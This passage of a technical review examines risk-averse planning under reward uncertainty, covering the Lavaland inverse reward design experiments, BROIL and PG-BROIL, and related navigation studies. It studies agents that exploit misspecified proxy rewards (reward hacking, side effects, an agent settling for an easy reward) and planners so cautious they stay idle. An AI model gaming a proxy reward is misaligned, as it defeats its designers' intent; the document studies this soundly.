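The other two conditions remove the terrain indicators. Instead, the robot observes 50 measurements per cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. The designer considers only grass, dirt and target, and must define her reward in terms of the measurements.

In the raw-observations condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells and fitted a linear regression to predict the reward (−0.2, +0.1 or +1) from the 50 measurements. They didn't use random weights here because most random rewards over so many features are uninteresting, according to a passage from the submitted draft quoted by an anonymous reviewer.

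The fitted reward still assigns lava an arbitrary value. Suppose there are only two measurements, one that distinguishes the safe terrains and another that is near 0 on all of them but 5 on lava. A weight of −10, 0 or +10 on the second measurement hardly changes any route in training, but it adds −50, 0 or +50 to the value of a lava cell. All three weights therefore remain plausible under the posterior, and the worst-case planner avoids lava even though no feature is dedicated to it.

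This depends on lava producing unusual measurements. If its 50 measurements resembled those of dirt, the reward posterior would be as narrow for lava as for dirt, and the robot would walk onto it. Ordinary dirt with odd readings could also look risky, and the robot would go around it unnecessarily. Counting lava entries would not reveal this error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the results with raw observations essentially matched those with indicators. They present all the results as bar charts without stating the values. The scale is marked up to 0.4 on the chart for the indicator conditions and up to 0.8 on the chart for the latent conditions, so bars of the same height in the two charts represent different shares of runs.

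### Why the classifier condition was hardest

In the classifier condition, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns these labels rewards of +0.1, −0.2 and +1. This condition is the closest to Alice's original story. All three robots did much worse in it than in the other conditions.

The literal robot does worse because the classifier has no label for lava and assigns each lava cell one of the other three. A lava cell labelled as target is worth +1, the same as the real target, so one mislabelled cell near the robot can be enough to attract it. If each map had five lava cells, each with an independent one-in-four chance of that label, 76% of maps would have at least one false target. The fitted reward in the raw-observations condition can also overvalue lava, but it may give a doubtful cell an intermediate value such as +0.3, whereas the classifier's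 labels allow only +1, +0.1 or −0.2.

The robots that use inverse reward design have a different problem, which is that they look for a true reward that is linear in the 50 measurements, but the training behaviour they learn from comes from planning on the labels. For example, suppose a single measurement is around 0 on dirt and around 1 on grass, and the classifier labels a cell as grass when the measurement exceeds 0.5. Two grass cells with measurements of 0.6 and 1.4 are both worth −0.2 under the proxy. The linear reward that gives typical dirt +0.1 and typical grass −0.2 would value them at −0.08 and −0.32. A robot planning on labels is therefore indifferent between the two cells, while one planning with the linear reward prefers the first. Any linear reward that separates dirt from grass would also value the two cells differently.

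The inference therefore has to find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is on lava. The first task is much easier with raw observations because the proxy is itself linear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the results this way, but they report no experiment that separates the two difficulties.

### The comparison of planners

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared six planners to find the one that worked best. Each planner combined one of two ways of taking the worst case (at each step, or once for the whole trajectory) with one of three reference points (the initial state, the training feature counts, or the log normalising constant). They tested the planners with the feature encodings of the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions.

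The choice of minimum made the biggest difference, and the per-step minimum was substantially more robust than the trajectory-wide one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the limited number of samples caused this, since only the trajectory-wide planner needs a single sample that is bad for every terrain at once.

This can matter even with two terrains. Suppose the robot has sampled only rewards 1 and 2 below and can either go straight, over three dirt cells and one lava cell, or take a detour over seven dirt cells. We leave out reference points to keep the example short.

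| | Dirt | Lava | Straight | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | −1 | −5.5 | −8.5 | −7 |
| Reward 2 | −1.3 | 0 | −3.9 | −9.1 |
| Worst case for the whole trajectory | | | −8.5 | −9.1 |
| Worst case at each step | −1.3 | −5.5 | −9.4 | −9.1 |

The trajectory-wide planner crosses the lava because a long walk on dirt scores worse under reward 2 than crossing one lava cell does under reward 1. The per-step planner combines the dirt weight from reward 2 with the lava weight from reward 1, so it takes the detour.

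If rewards 1 and 2 were the only possibilities, the trajectory-wide planner would be right to cross, since crossing guarantees at least −8.5 and the detour only −9.1. The per-step planner makes the better choice if the true posterior also contains a reward with both bad weights that the sample missed. The researchers could test their explanation by increasing the number of samples, but they report no such test. If the gap between the planners closed, the shortage of samples would be the cause. If it stayed open, the per-step planner would be doing better simply because it is more pessimistic.

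The training feature counts performed best of the reference points. "Inverse Reward Design" attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and 95% of the cells on a test map do have terrain types seen in training, in the same proportions. On a map that was half lava, few routes would match the training feature counts, and this reference might lose its advantage.

The main experiment presumably used the winning combination, the per-step minimum measured against training feature counts. The researchers chose this planner using the feature encodings of the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, which may have inflated its results there. Even if six planners were equally good and differed only through random variation, the best of the six would on average look about 1.3 standard errors better than a typical one. The literal optimiser did not benefit from such selection.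 The two latent conditions are a fairer test because they played no part in the choice, although they too have 5% lava on the test maps.

Selection is unlikely to account for the whole result. The difference between the minima was large, and there is a clear reason to expect the method, but not the literal robot, to avoid lava.

### A careful robot or an idle one

A robot that stays in a safe starting cell never enters lava. Suppose we run three robots 100 times each and get these invented results.

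| Robot | Runs that enter lava | Runs that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30 | 70 |
| Careful | 5 | 95 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

By the measure used in Lavaland, the idle robot is the best of the three. The regret and the share of runs that reached the target would have distinguished a careful robot from an idle one, but the 2017 results include neither. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate for the two-sensor condition, the robot goes to the real target, so it was not idle in every run, but one example cannot show how often the robots gave up.

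Cautious planning can leave a robot idle. In a different gridworld, Liampas (2023) found that two cautious planners both kept the robot close to its starting cell, because moving on brought a large penalty for uncertainty and little reward. One planner used the lowest of 100 sampled rewards for each state, and the other subtracted 100 times the variance.

The lava count also treats one step on lava the same as ten, and it ignores what the robot does elsewhere. A robot that avoids lava by walking over a lot of grass gets the same score as one that follows a dirt path.

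Caution also always helps in Lavaland, because the only unfamiliar terrain on the test maps is harmful. A test map with valuable unfamiliar terrain, such as gold, would have shown how much reward the planner loses by avoiding everything new.

The main experiment compares a literal robot, which plans on a fixed reward, with robots that infer a posterior over rewards and plan risk-aversely. It includes no robot that infers a posterior and then maximises the average return, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the inference and how much from the caution.

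Another useful comparison would have been a much simpler robot that avoids any cell whose features lie far from those in its training environment. It might enter lava about as rarely as the risk-averse planner, at least in the side-effects condition, where lava is the only terrain that activates a new indicator. A reward posterior assigns values to both grass and doubtful cells, so its advantage should appear in trade-offs that the lava count doesn't measure, such as how much grass to cross to avoid a doubtful cell.

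### The designer and the missing settings

The researchers used random proxy reward weights in the indicator conditions and picked the weights +1, +0.1 and −0.2 themselves in the latent conditions. The experiments therefore do not test the inference's central assumption, that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the training environment.

A random proxy may even violate that assumption. If it happened to value grass above dirt, the robot would infer that the designer likes grass and walk over it, against the true reward. The lava count would not reflect this error.

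A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the test problems "simple toy MDPs" and considered them suitable as illustrations, but wanted to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. Ratner and colleagues collected proxy rewards from people in 2018, but their agent planned with the posterior mean, so that study did not test worst-case planning with a human designer either.

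Another reviewer asked what the error bars in the results chart stood for. The published caption does not explain them, and the paper does not give the number of runs. If the true share of runs entering lava were 30%, the standard error of the measured share would be about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and about 4.6 with 100. Without the number of runs, a reader cannot judge whether a small difference between the two approximations of the normalising constant is due to chance.

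The paper also leaves out the size of the grid, the designer rationality $\beta$, the number of sampled rewards and the prior. The prior matters most, because in the side-effects condition it largely determines how low the sampled rewards for lava can be. With a wide prior and many samples, the per-step planner would avoid lava almost regardless of the proxy. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess these settings and might get quite different results.

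Nobody appears to have published an independent reimplementation of the four Lavaland conditions. The closest work is the 2023 gridworld that Liampas published on GitHub, which adapts part of the code from *Active Inverse Reward Design*. That grid has goals, walls and a vector of features in each cell, but no lava, sensors or classifier. Liampas did not compare the per-step minimum with the trajectory-wide one, or test the three reference points against each other. The evidence that the per-step minimum and the training feature counts work best in Lavaland still comes from the preliminary 2017 comparison.

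## Experiments that vary the degree of caution

Each robot in Lavaland either took the proxy reward literally or planned for the worst case. Later experiments test degrees of caution in between, and several include a planner missing from Lavaland, which infers a reward posterior and maximises the average return. Uncertainty about the reward in these experiments comes from priors the researchers chose, demonstrations, or a program that answers questions in place of a designer. None repeats the 2017 setup, in which a designer writes a proxy for one environment and the agent acts in another.

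### Repairing some of the machines

BROIL, the algorithm from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximises a weighted mix of the average return and CVaR. Lowering $\lambda$, the weight on the average, makes the agent more cautious.

The first experiment is set in a factory with many machines whose parts are expensive to replace. Leaving a machine alone may damage it, at a cost the agent does not know. The model has four states for the machine's age, and in each state the agent can replace the parts or do nothing. The prior for the cost of doing nothing has a low average but a long tail, and the tail grows as the machine ages. The agent sees no demonstrations, and it uses CVaR at level 0.99 with 2,000 rewards drawn from the prior.

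At $\lambda = 1$ the agent never replaces the parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaces them in the last state and sometimes in the second and third. Between these settings, the probability of replacement rises as $\lambda$ falls.

Replacing parts only sometimes is a sensible policy here because the factory has many machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two candidate rewards. Under the more likely one, leaving a machine alone costs 2 and replacing its parts costs 12. Under the other, leaving it alone costs 20 and replacing them costs 8. Replacing nothing could cost 20 per machine, and replacing everything could cost 12. Replacing the parts in nine of eleven machines costs about 10.2 per machine under either reward.

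When the researchers plotted average return against CVaR for different values of $\lambda$, they found that a small drop in average return gave a large improvement in CVaR. This trade-off depends on the prior they chose, which has a long tail of rare, large losses that repairs can prevent with little reduction in average return. With a short-tailed prior, there would be much less to protect against.

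### Red cells that no demonstrator crossed

In a second experiment, the agent sees one demonstration in a small gridworld with red cells, white cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The demonstrator heads for the exit along white cells. The demonstration does not cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells, so the agent must decide how strongly to avoid them. It samples 2,000 rewards from a posterior based on the demonstration and uses CVaR at 0.95.

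The researchers kept the posterior fixed and changed the reference point. With the absolute objective, the agent scores a plan by its own return, and even at $\lambda = 0$ it takes a shortcut through a red cell at the far right. With the baseline-relative objective, it subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same sampled reward. At $\lambda = 0$ it avoids red cells completely, and it accepts shortcuts through them only as $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 1$ the reference point makes no difference, and the agent cuts through the red cells.

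The most cautious setting can lead to opposite choices, as this invented example shows. Suppose the demonstrator crossed six white cells and the agent has sampled two rewards. Reward A gives white −0.6 and red −0.8, and reward B gives white −0.1 and red −1.

| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Worst return | Worst, relative to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: one red, two white | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
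| Way round: six white | −3.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

By the absolute objective, the long walk is the bigger risk, because white cells might be nearly as bad as red ones. By the relative objective, the long walk carries no risk at all, since the demonstrator did the same. An appendix to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* gives the general form. For sampled weights $w_i$, the score relative to the demonstrator is

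$$\sum_j w_{i,j}\left(\mu_{\pi,j} - \mu_{E,j}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\pi,j}$ is the agent's expected count of feature $j$ and $\mu_{E,j}$ is the demonstrator's. Uncertainty about a feature's weight drops out when the two counts are equal and matters more as they diverge. This is the same subtraction as the training-behaviour reference in Lavaland, with a demonstrator's feature counts in place of those the proxy produced. Of the studies in this section, only the red-cell experiment compares two reference points.

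The experiment also includes two older methods. LPAL is a max-min method that protects against every reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, however badly that reward fits the demonstration. The worst such reward puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstrator's, with the sign that makes the difference lower the agent's score. The agent therefore does best by copying the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, and it is penalized as much for crossing fewer white cells than she did as for crossing more. It avoided red but moved partly at random and did not always leave quickly. The other method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also matches the counts but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. It sometimes crossed red and sometimes walked away from the exit.

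The researchers scored all the policies on the 2,000 sampled rewards, and both versions of BROIL clearly did better than the two older methods. Part of that result was guaranteed, because BROIL finds the policy with the highest mix of average and CVaR on those same samples. The comparison shows how far the older methods fall short under this posterior, but not which policy the demonstrator would have preferred, since nobody specified her true reward.

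In one state, the absolute policy departed from the demonstrator's move. The researchers attribute this to the posterior's rationality setting of 10, which allows for occasional mistakes in the demonstration. With a larger value, the policy copied all her moves.

### Average, worst case and the settings between

BROIL needs a list of states and known dynamics. PG-BROIL, the 2021 extension, trains a neural network by trial and error and can handle continuous movement. It runs the current policy, scores each run under every sampled reward, and makes actions that scored well more likely. Rewards under which the policy is doing badly get more weight. With CVaR at level $\alpha$, a reward in the worst $1-\alpha$ share has weight $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ and any other has weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$ these weights are 4.8 and 0.8, so a reward in the worst 5%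 counts six times as much as any other.

The researchers started with three tasks for which they specified the distribution over rewards by hand. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole on a track, and the reward is the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. In a navigation task, a point moves to a goal past patches of grey ground that might be easy grass or hide holes. In a reaching task, a two-jointed arm moves to a target on a table with a red region that might hold something fragile.

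| Task | What is in doubt | Average reward per step | Worst reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Being one unit left of centre | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Navigation | Being on grey ground | +5 | −500 |
| Reaching | Being in the red region | +1.4 | −2 |

(The formula printed for the navigation task would make −500 a bonus, but the text treats it as the disaster.)

In all three tasks, the doubtful option has the higher average return. At lower $\lambda$, the agents had lower average returns but better results in the worst cases. The point agent went straight through the grey ground when $\lambda$ was high, partly avoided it at 0.45, and took a longer path that avoided almost all of it when $\lambda$ was low. The arm entered the red region in a smaller share of episodes as $\lambda$ fell.

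These three tasks provide little evidence about CVaR itself, because in each one it equals the strict worst case. The worst reward has a probability of about 14% in CartPole, 5% in navigation and 10% in reaching. The CVaR levels were 0.95, 0.96 and 0.9, so the tails cover only 5%, 4% and 10% of the probability, and the worst reward alone fills them. Changing $\lambda$ therefore shifts weight between the average and the same worst-case rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used.

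The most cautious setting did not always produce the most cautious agent. In the navigation task, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ had both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the one trained at 0.2. Training at $\lambda = 0$ must therefore have failed to find the policy that maximises CVaR, since no other policy can have a higher CVaR than that one. The researchers attribute this to the abrupt way in which a reward enters or leaves the tail during training. They also tried an exponential utility, which changes smoothly, and got similar results, so the abruptness may not be the whole explanation. With the exponential utility, the agent still crossed the edge of the grey ground at $\lambda$ of 0 and 0.2, whereas the CVaR agent avoided it entirely at both settings.

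The researchers also found that $\lambda$ had little or no effect when the CVaR level was 0.8 or lower. The reaching task shows how this can happen. At any level below 0.7, the worst outcomes that CVaR averages include enough +2 outcomes to make the CVaR of the red region positive, so even an agent with no weight on the overall average would enter it. With the navigation prior, however, the CVaR of grey ground is still −135 at a level of 0.8, so whether a given level produces caution may depend on the prior.

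### The same posterior with and without caution

Three further PG-BROIL experiments include the comparison missing from the Lavaland experiments. The agent uses Bayesian REX to infer a posterior over rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One version maximises the average return over this posterior, and another maximises the mix of average and CVaR. The other baselines imitate the demonstrations or fit a single reward.

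The reaching task is the one most like the lava example. The agent learns from five comparisons between demonstrations. In these demonstrations, the red region is never near the target and the arm never enters the region. In the test environments, the region is sometimes in the arm's way. The posterior is concentrated on rewards that favor reaching the target, but its weights for the red region range from −1 to +1.

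| Task | Measure (average per episode) | Maximise the average | Mix of average and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Steps in the red region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reaching | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| TrashBot | Pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot | Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The cautious arm stayed out of the region and reached the target about as well as the other. This addresses a concern that the lava count left open, that a careful robot may just be idle. Time at the target matters as a second measure because two of the imitation baselines spent only about two steps in the red region but also only about five at the target. The results vary a great deal between episodes (the standard deviation for the 13.5 is 35), and they come from only three training runs.

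An agent that plans on the posterior's average weights acts on them even when their signs are accidental. The averaging agent entered the region because its average weight was positive, but no demonstration gave any information about the region, so the sign was presumably an accident of the prior or of the small sample.

In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of its grey border. It learns from three comparisons between runs that a researcher steered by hand. Time in the white area correlates with the preferred runs, so the posterior leaves open whether the person cares about trash or about being on white. The average reward under the posterior values the two roughly equally, and the robot that maximizes it wanders around the white area without picking up much. Some of the sampled rewards give white a negative weight, so that only trash is valuable. The cautious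 robot takes these samples into account and collects five times as much trash as the averaging robot.

The difference in objectives cannot explain the whole gap, though. The trash lies inside the white area, so a robot rewarded for both could collect it without losing any reward for being on white, and a perfect planner would do so even on the average reward. The averaging robot seems to have settled for an easy reward during training, and the researchers suspect the same of a baseline that fits a single reward. Caution may have helped here mainly by removing the easy reward.

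The posterior for this task consisted of 20 sampled rewards, so at a CVaR level of 0.95 the CVaR term is again the return under the single worst sample. An appendix reports another set of TrashBot results, in which PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the border, compared with 0.1 in the main table. The large advantage in trash collected is therefore better supported than the near-perfect avoidance of the border.

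In the third experiment, which used the Atari game Boxing, the cautious agent landed 23.9 more hits than it took, while none of the five other methods had a margin above 1.7. The averaging agent stayed close to the opponent to score and ignored the risk of being hit.

The researchers report that the best value of $\lambda$ in these three experiments was 0.15 for reaching, 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. The averaging agent has no such setting to tune. The larger difficulty is that the best values differ widely, and the researchers found them by comparing performance on the real task. A designer cannot run that comparison before the robot meets unfamiliar terrain.

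### Caution while the agent is still learning

In a single-author preprint with simulated designers, Liampas studied how much caution reduces performance during learning. The agent learns from the batches of questions described earlier. After each batch, a cautious planner and a planner that maximises the average reward find routes on a fixed set of test grids.

The preprint compares four cautious planners. Two score each state by its average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance of that reward. The other two use the lowest reward for each state among 10 or 100 samples. The planner that subtracts the variance with a coefficient of 1 had the best combination of low regret and low variance, and was the quickest to reach the optimal route.

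While the posterior was still wide, even that planner took very safe routes and earned much less true reward than the planner without caution. The loss disappeared abruptly at about the point where the planner without caution also became optimal, because by then the agent knew the reward almost exactly. Until then, caution reduced the variance of return across the agent's own posterior.

Liampas also warns of a worse version of "blindness to success", in which an agent with a high enough variance coefficient may choose a guaranteed harm over an uncertain benefit. This happened in the earlier example, where the variance penalty favoured a guaranteed −7 over a plan that returned −6 or +10. A planner that judges each plan by its lowest sampled reward would not make this mistake there, since −6 is better than −7.

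One test adds features batch by batch, which is the closest any of these studies comes to Alice's problem. It used six batches of five environments, with two questions per batch. In each new batch, features that had been zero in every earlier environment could take other values. The agent performed optimally after about 40 posterior updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the agent was very uncertain, the cautious planner had about half the variance of the other planner.

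Each batch has ten updates, from two questions in each of five environments, so the 40th update comes at the end of the fourth batch. If the features were introduced evenly, as in the schedule Liampas gives as an example, those in the last two batches had not yet appeared. The agent therefore seems to have inferred their weights without encountering them. It could do this if it was choosing from a limited list of complete reward functions, because the familiar features might have been enough to identify one function, which would also include weights for the unseen features. A real designer's dislike of grass need not determine what she thinks of lava, so learning about new terrain could take much longer outside the simulation.

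### Mud that the robot had not seen

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested a similar idea on a simulated ground vehicle in a three-dimensional village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person steered the vehicle almost entirely along asphalt in an area without mud. The vehicle then had to drive three routes in areas with mud.

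The method considers 64 rewards, in which each terrain has a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. It computes a posterior from the demonstrations and uses entropy to measure the uncertainty in each terrain's weight, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the vehicle uses the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it uses the weight's posterior average. The planner of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compares many sampled rewards as it plans, whereas this method fixes a single set of weights after training.

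The baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the one reward that best fits the demonstrations. Since mud never appeared in the demonstrations, its weight stayed at the starting value of 0. Grass received −0.3, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass, the same mistake Rob makes with lava. The researchers tried their own method with two priors, a nearly uniform one and a Dirichlet prior that favors some terrains over others.

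| Route | Share in mud: baseline | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior | Path length: baseline | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 465 | 455 | 493 |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The vehicle avoided the mud entirely on two routes, and its path was much longer only on the second, by about 60%.

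The cautious rule never took effect in the paper's experiments. Its threshold was 0.99, and the entropy for mud was only 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior. The vehicle therefore used the average weight for every terrain, which for mud was −0.687 with the uniform prior and −1.253 with the Dirichlet prior. With the uniform prior, the average for mud comes mostly from the range of weights the researchers allowed. Once asphalt is known to be worth 1, the remaining combinations alone give mud an average of −0.6. The study shows that planning on a posterior average can be safer than planning on a single fitted reward that leaves unseen terrain at zero, but it does not test whether risk aversion adds anything.

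Ellis and colleagues say that a stricter threshold of 0.95 with the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud −2. The vehicle would then have had no reason to prefer grass, which the demonstrator had at least touched, to mud, which she had never seen.

### Robots since 2025

More recent work on robot navigation uses the same measures of risk, but mostly for uncertainty about things other than the reward. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) plans with the CVaR of a learned distribution of terrain risk. *RCSP* (2026), on navigation among moving obstacles, applies CVaR to sampled futures. Its argument against planning for the single worst sample resembles the earlier one about implausible rewards. One extreme or noisy future can determine the command, so the robot may brake, hesitate or fail to finish its route.

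*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) varies caution by raising the cost that a walking robot's planner assigns to uncertain terrain. As this cost rises, the paths change from short and risky to conservative, much as they did in the PG-BROIL navigation task. In simulated runs, planning with this cost led to the highest median progress towards the goal. A baseline that penalised rough ground was too cautious where that ground was passable. The uncertainty is about whether the robot can move safely, not about what its designer wants.

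*TravSUITE* (2026) is closer to inverse reward design, since it uses uncertainty-aware inverse reinforcement learning to learn how passable off-road terrain is. But the uncertainty its introduction stresses comes from noise and blocked views in the robot's map. No robot or driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply a risk measure to a posterior over a designer's reward. One obstacle is estimating the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that some earlier work gave up crucial parts of the uncertainty estimate to handle larger problems.

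### Where the true rewards came from

The studies define a good result differently, which limits how far their findings apply to a real designer. For machine replacement and the red cells, the researchers scored plans on the same distribution the agent had used for planning. This test cannot reveal an error in that distribution. If the true cost of doing nothing had a longer tail than the prior allowed, even the most cautious agent would have underestimated it, and the plotted frontier would look the same.

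The grids used by Liampas do have a known true reward. A program that knows this reward answers the questions, choosing among the options with probabilities that match a rational decision-maker, much as the agent assumes. The agent's model of the designer is therefore nearly correct. If it were exactly correct, the true reward would be a random draw from the agent's posterior, so a plan's average return over the posterior would equal its average true return, and no plan could do better than the one that maximises it. The extra regret of the cautious planners is therefore what the theory predicts. Caution could reduce average regret only in a test where the designers make mistakes that the agent's model leaves out, such as Alice mistaking lava for red clay.

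The reaching arm, TrashBot and Boxing come closer to such a test, because the researchers scored the agents on the intended task and the agent's posterior was partly wrong. The averaging agent, for example, gave the red region a positive weight. Caution also improved the results most clearly in these experiments. But the inputs were comparisons between demonstrations, and the researchers provided or generated all of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik note that BROIL could instead take its distribution from inverse reward design, which they leave to future work.

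## What the caution costs to compute, against a penalty term

Computing time hardly matters on the small grids in most of these experiments, but on larger problems it can determine which methods a designer can use. An agent with a reward posterior first infers the posterior in the training environment, then plans in each test environment. A penalty term needs no inference, but the agent has to compute the penalty, and someone has to choose its weight.

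### Inferring the posterior

To estimate the normalising constant by sampling, the agent has to plan with each sampled proxy in the training environment. With 100 samples, it solves 100 planning problems, plus one for Alice's own proxy. The agent can reuse the resulting feature counts for every candidate reward, because the behaviour a proxy produces does not depend on the true reward. Scoring a candidate then takes only a few multiplications per proxy.

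Inference takes much more computing because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a term for the candidate itself, which requires solving a separate planning problem for each candidate. With 1,000 candidates, that means solving 1,101 planning problems instead of 101. They report that the term helped but not by how much, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement justifies about eleven times the computing.

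The constant borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning needs no sampled proxies, but it is a sum over every trajectory and must be computed separately for each candidate. In a grid where moves always succeed, the agent can compute it without listing the trajectories. It works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning, but sums over the actions at each step instead of picking the best one. This takes about as long as solving one planning problem, so 1,000 candidates take about as long as 1,000 planning problems.

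Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this planning a bottleneck during inference. To reduce it, they suggest agent models that plan approximately, or meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. They give no running times.

BROIL, the algorithm in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, depends on a similar inference when it learns from demonstrations, and solves a planning problem for every reward it tries. The researchers discarded the first 500 draws and thinned the rest because successive draws resemble each other. If they kept one draw in five, the 2,000 rewards in the red-cell experiment took 10,500 planning problems. Solving that many is quick on a tiny grid, but at one second per problem it would take almost three hours.

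An agent that works through a fixed list of candidates can divide them among many processors. BROIL's inference is harder to divide because it proposes each new candidate from the one before. With a fixed list, the agent can also try other priors or other values of the designer rationality $\beta$ without further planning, because the stored feature counts do not depend on either. Adding a proxy for a second training environment, however, requires planning for every candidate again in that environment.

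### Planning with the posterior

Planning on the average reward requires solving one ordinary planning problem in each test environment. Planning on the per-step minimum also requires solving only one, after the agent finds the lowest sampled reward for each cell. For 100 cells, 1,000 samples and four features, that extra step takes 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

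The trajectory-wide minimum needs a linear program, in which the planner maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting less according to the discount factor $\gamma$. Every policy has such a table of visits, and a table belongs to some policy if it satisfies

$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s', \qquad u \geq 0.$$

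Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The condition says that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. (With a fixed horizon, as in Lavaland, $u$ needs a separate entry for each time step.)

The return under a sampled reward $r_i$ is the sum of visits times rewards, $r_i^{\top}u$. The planner therefore solves

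$$\max_{u,\,B}\ B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \leq r_i^{\top}u - c_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N,$$

together with the conditions on $u$. $B$ is the return that the plan guarantees over the sample, and $c_i$ is the value of the reference point under $r_i$. Each sampled reward adds one constraint.

For CVaR, the program also has a variable $z_i$ for each reward, which measures how far the return falls short of a threshold $\sigma$:

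$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \geq \sigma - r_i^{\top}u, \quad z_i \geq 0.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of reward $i$, usually $1/N$. This is the earlier formula for CVaR with the shortfalls written as separate variables, so the planner can choose the policy and the threshold together. For the mix of average and CVaR, the planner multiplies this objective by one minus the weight on the average, then adds the average return times that weight.

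The main text of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* correctly has a minus sign in front of the shortfalls, but the appendix has a plus sign. With a plus, a planner could raise its score without limit by making the shortfalls larger.

The program grows with the number of samples. A 60-by-60 grid with four actions has 14,400 entries in $u$. With 2,000 sampled rewards, the CVaR program has 16,401 variables and 5,600 constraints, not counting nonnegativity constraints. Each of the 2,000 sample constraints can involve all 14,400 entries. If the reward is linear, the planner can add one variable for each total feature count, so that each sample constraint involves only those few totals instead.

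BROIL's linear program took an average of 119.34 seconds on a grid of this size, using standard Python software on a laptop. The paper doesn't report how many sampled rewards that test used. Further tests varied the number of states with 200 rewards fixed, and the number of rewards with 100 states fixed. The paper compares its two minutes with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method handled randomness in the agent's moves and assumed a known reward. The two minutes also exclude the inference that produces the sampled rewards.

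LPAL, the max-min method that BROIL outperformed in the red-cell experiment, is a form of worst-case planning that requires no inference. It needs only two constraints per feature, so four features need eight constraints instead of 2,000.

All these programs allow the agent to choose at random between actions. If an engineer requires a single fixed route, the planner needs integer variables, and the polynomial-time guarantee for linear programs no longer applies.

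### Where planning becomes hard

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* cites a proof that optimising value at risk is NP-hard in general when the reward is uncertain. This means that an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

With 20 equally likely rewards and a level of 0.75, the planner may ignore any five rewards, and it must find the five whose removal leaves the best guarantee under the other 15. There are 15,504 ways to choose them. With 40 rewards and ten to ignore, there are about 848 million. A good algorithm would not try them all, but no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. CVaR avoids this search because the shortfalls in its program identify the worst rewards automatically.

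For minimax regret, the answer depends on what is uncertain. Suppose the agent has a finite list of sampled rewards and may randomise. It first solves one planning problem per reward to find the best return $V_i^*$, and then solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^* - r_i^{\top}u \leq \delta \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N.$$

This is another linear program, so it takes polynomial time. The extra computation is in the $V_i^*$, which depend on the map. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the agent solves 1,000 planning problems in every test environment before it can compare plans.

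Regan and Boutilier let the true reward lie anywhere within linear bounds. The worst case is then always at a corner of the permitted region, but there can be too many corners to list. For example, an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each of 400 state-action pairs give $2^{400}$ corners. Their method starts with a short list of rewards and solves a program like the one above. It then searches for the reward under which the resulting policy has the largest regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse.

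In the experiments, the method needed few rounds, but each search was slow because it required solving an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per state-action pair. Letting those variables take fractional values made the search fast, but the method may then stop too early and return only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

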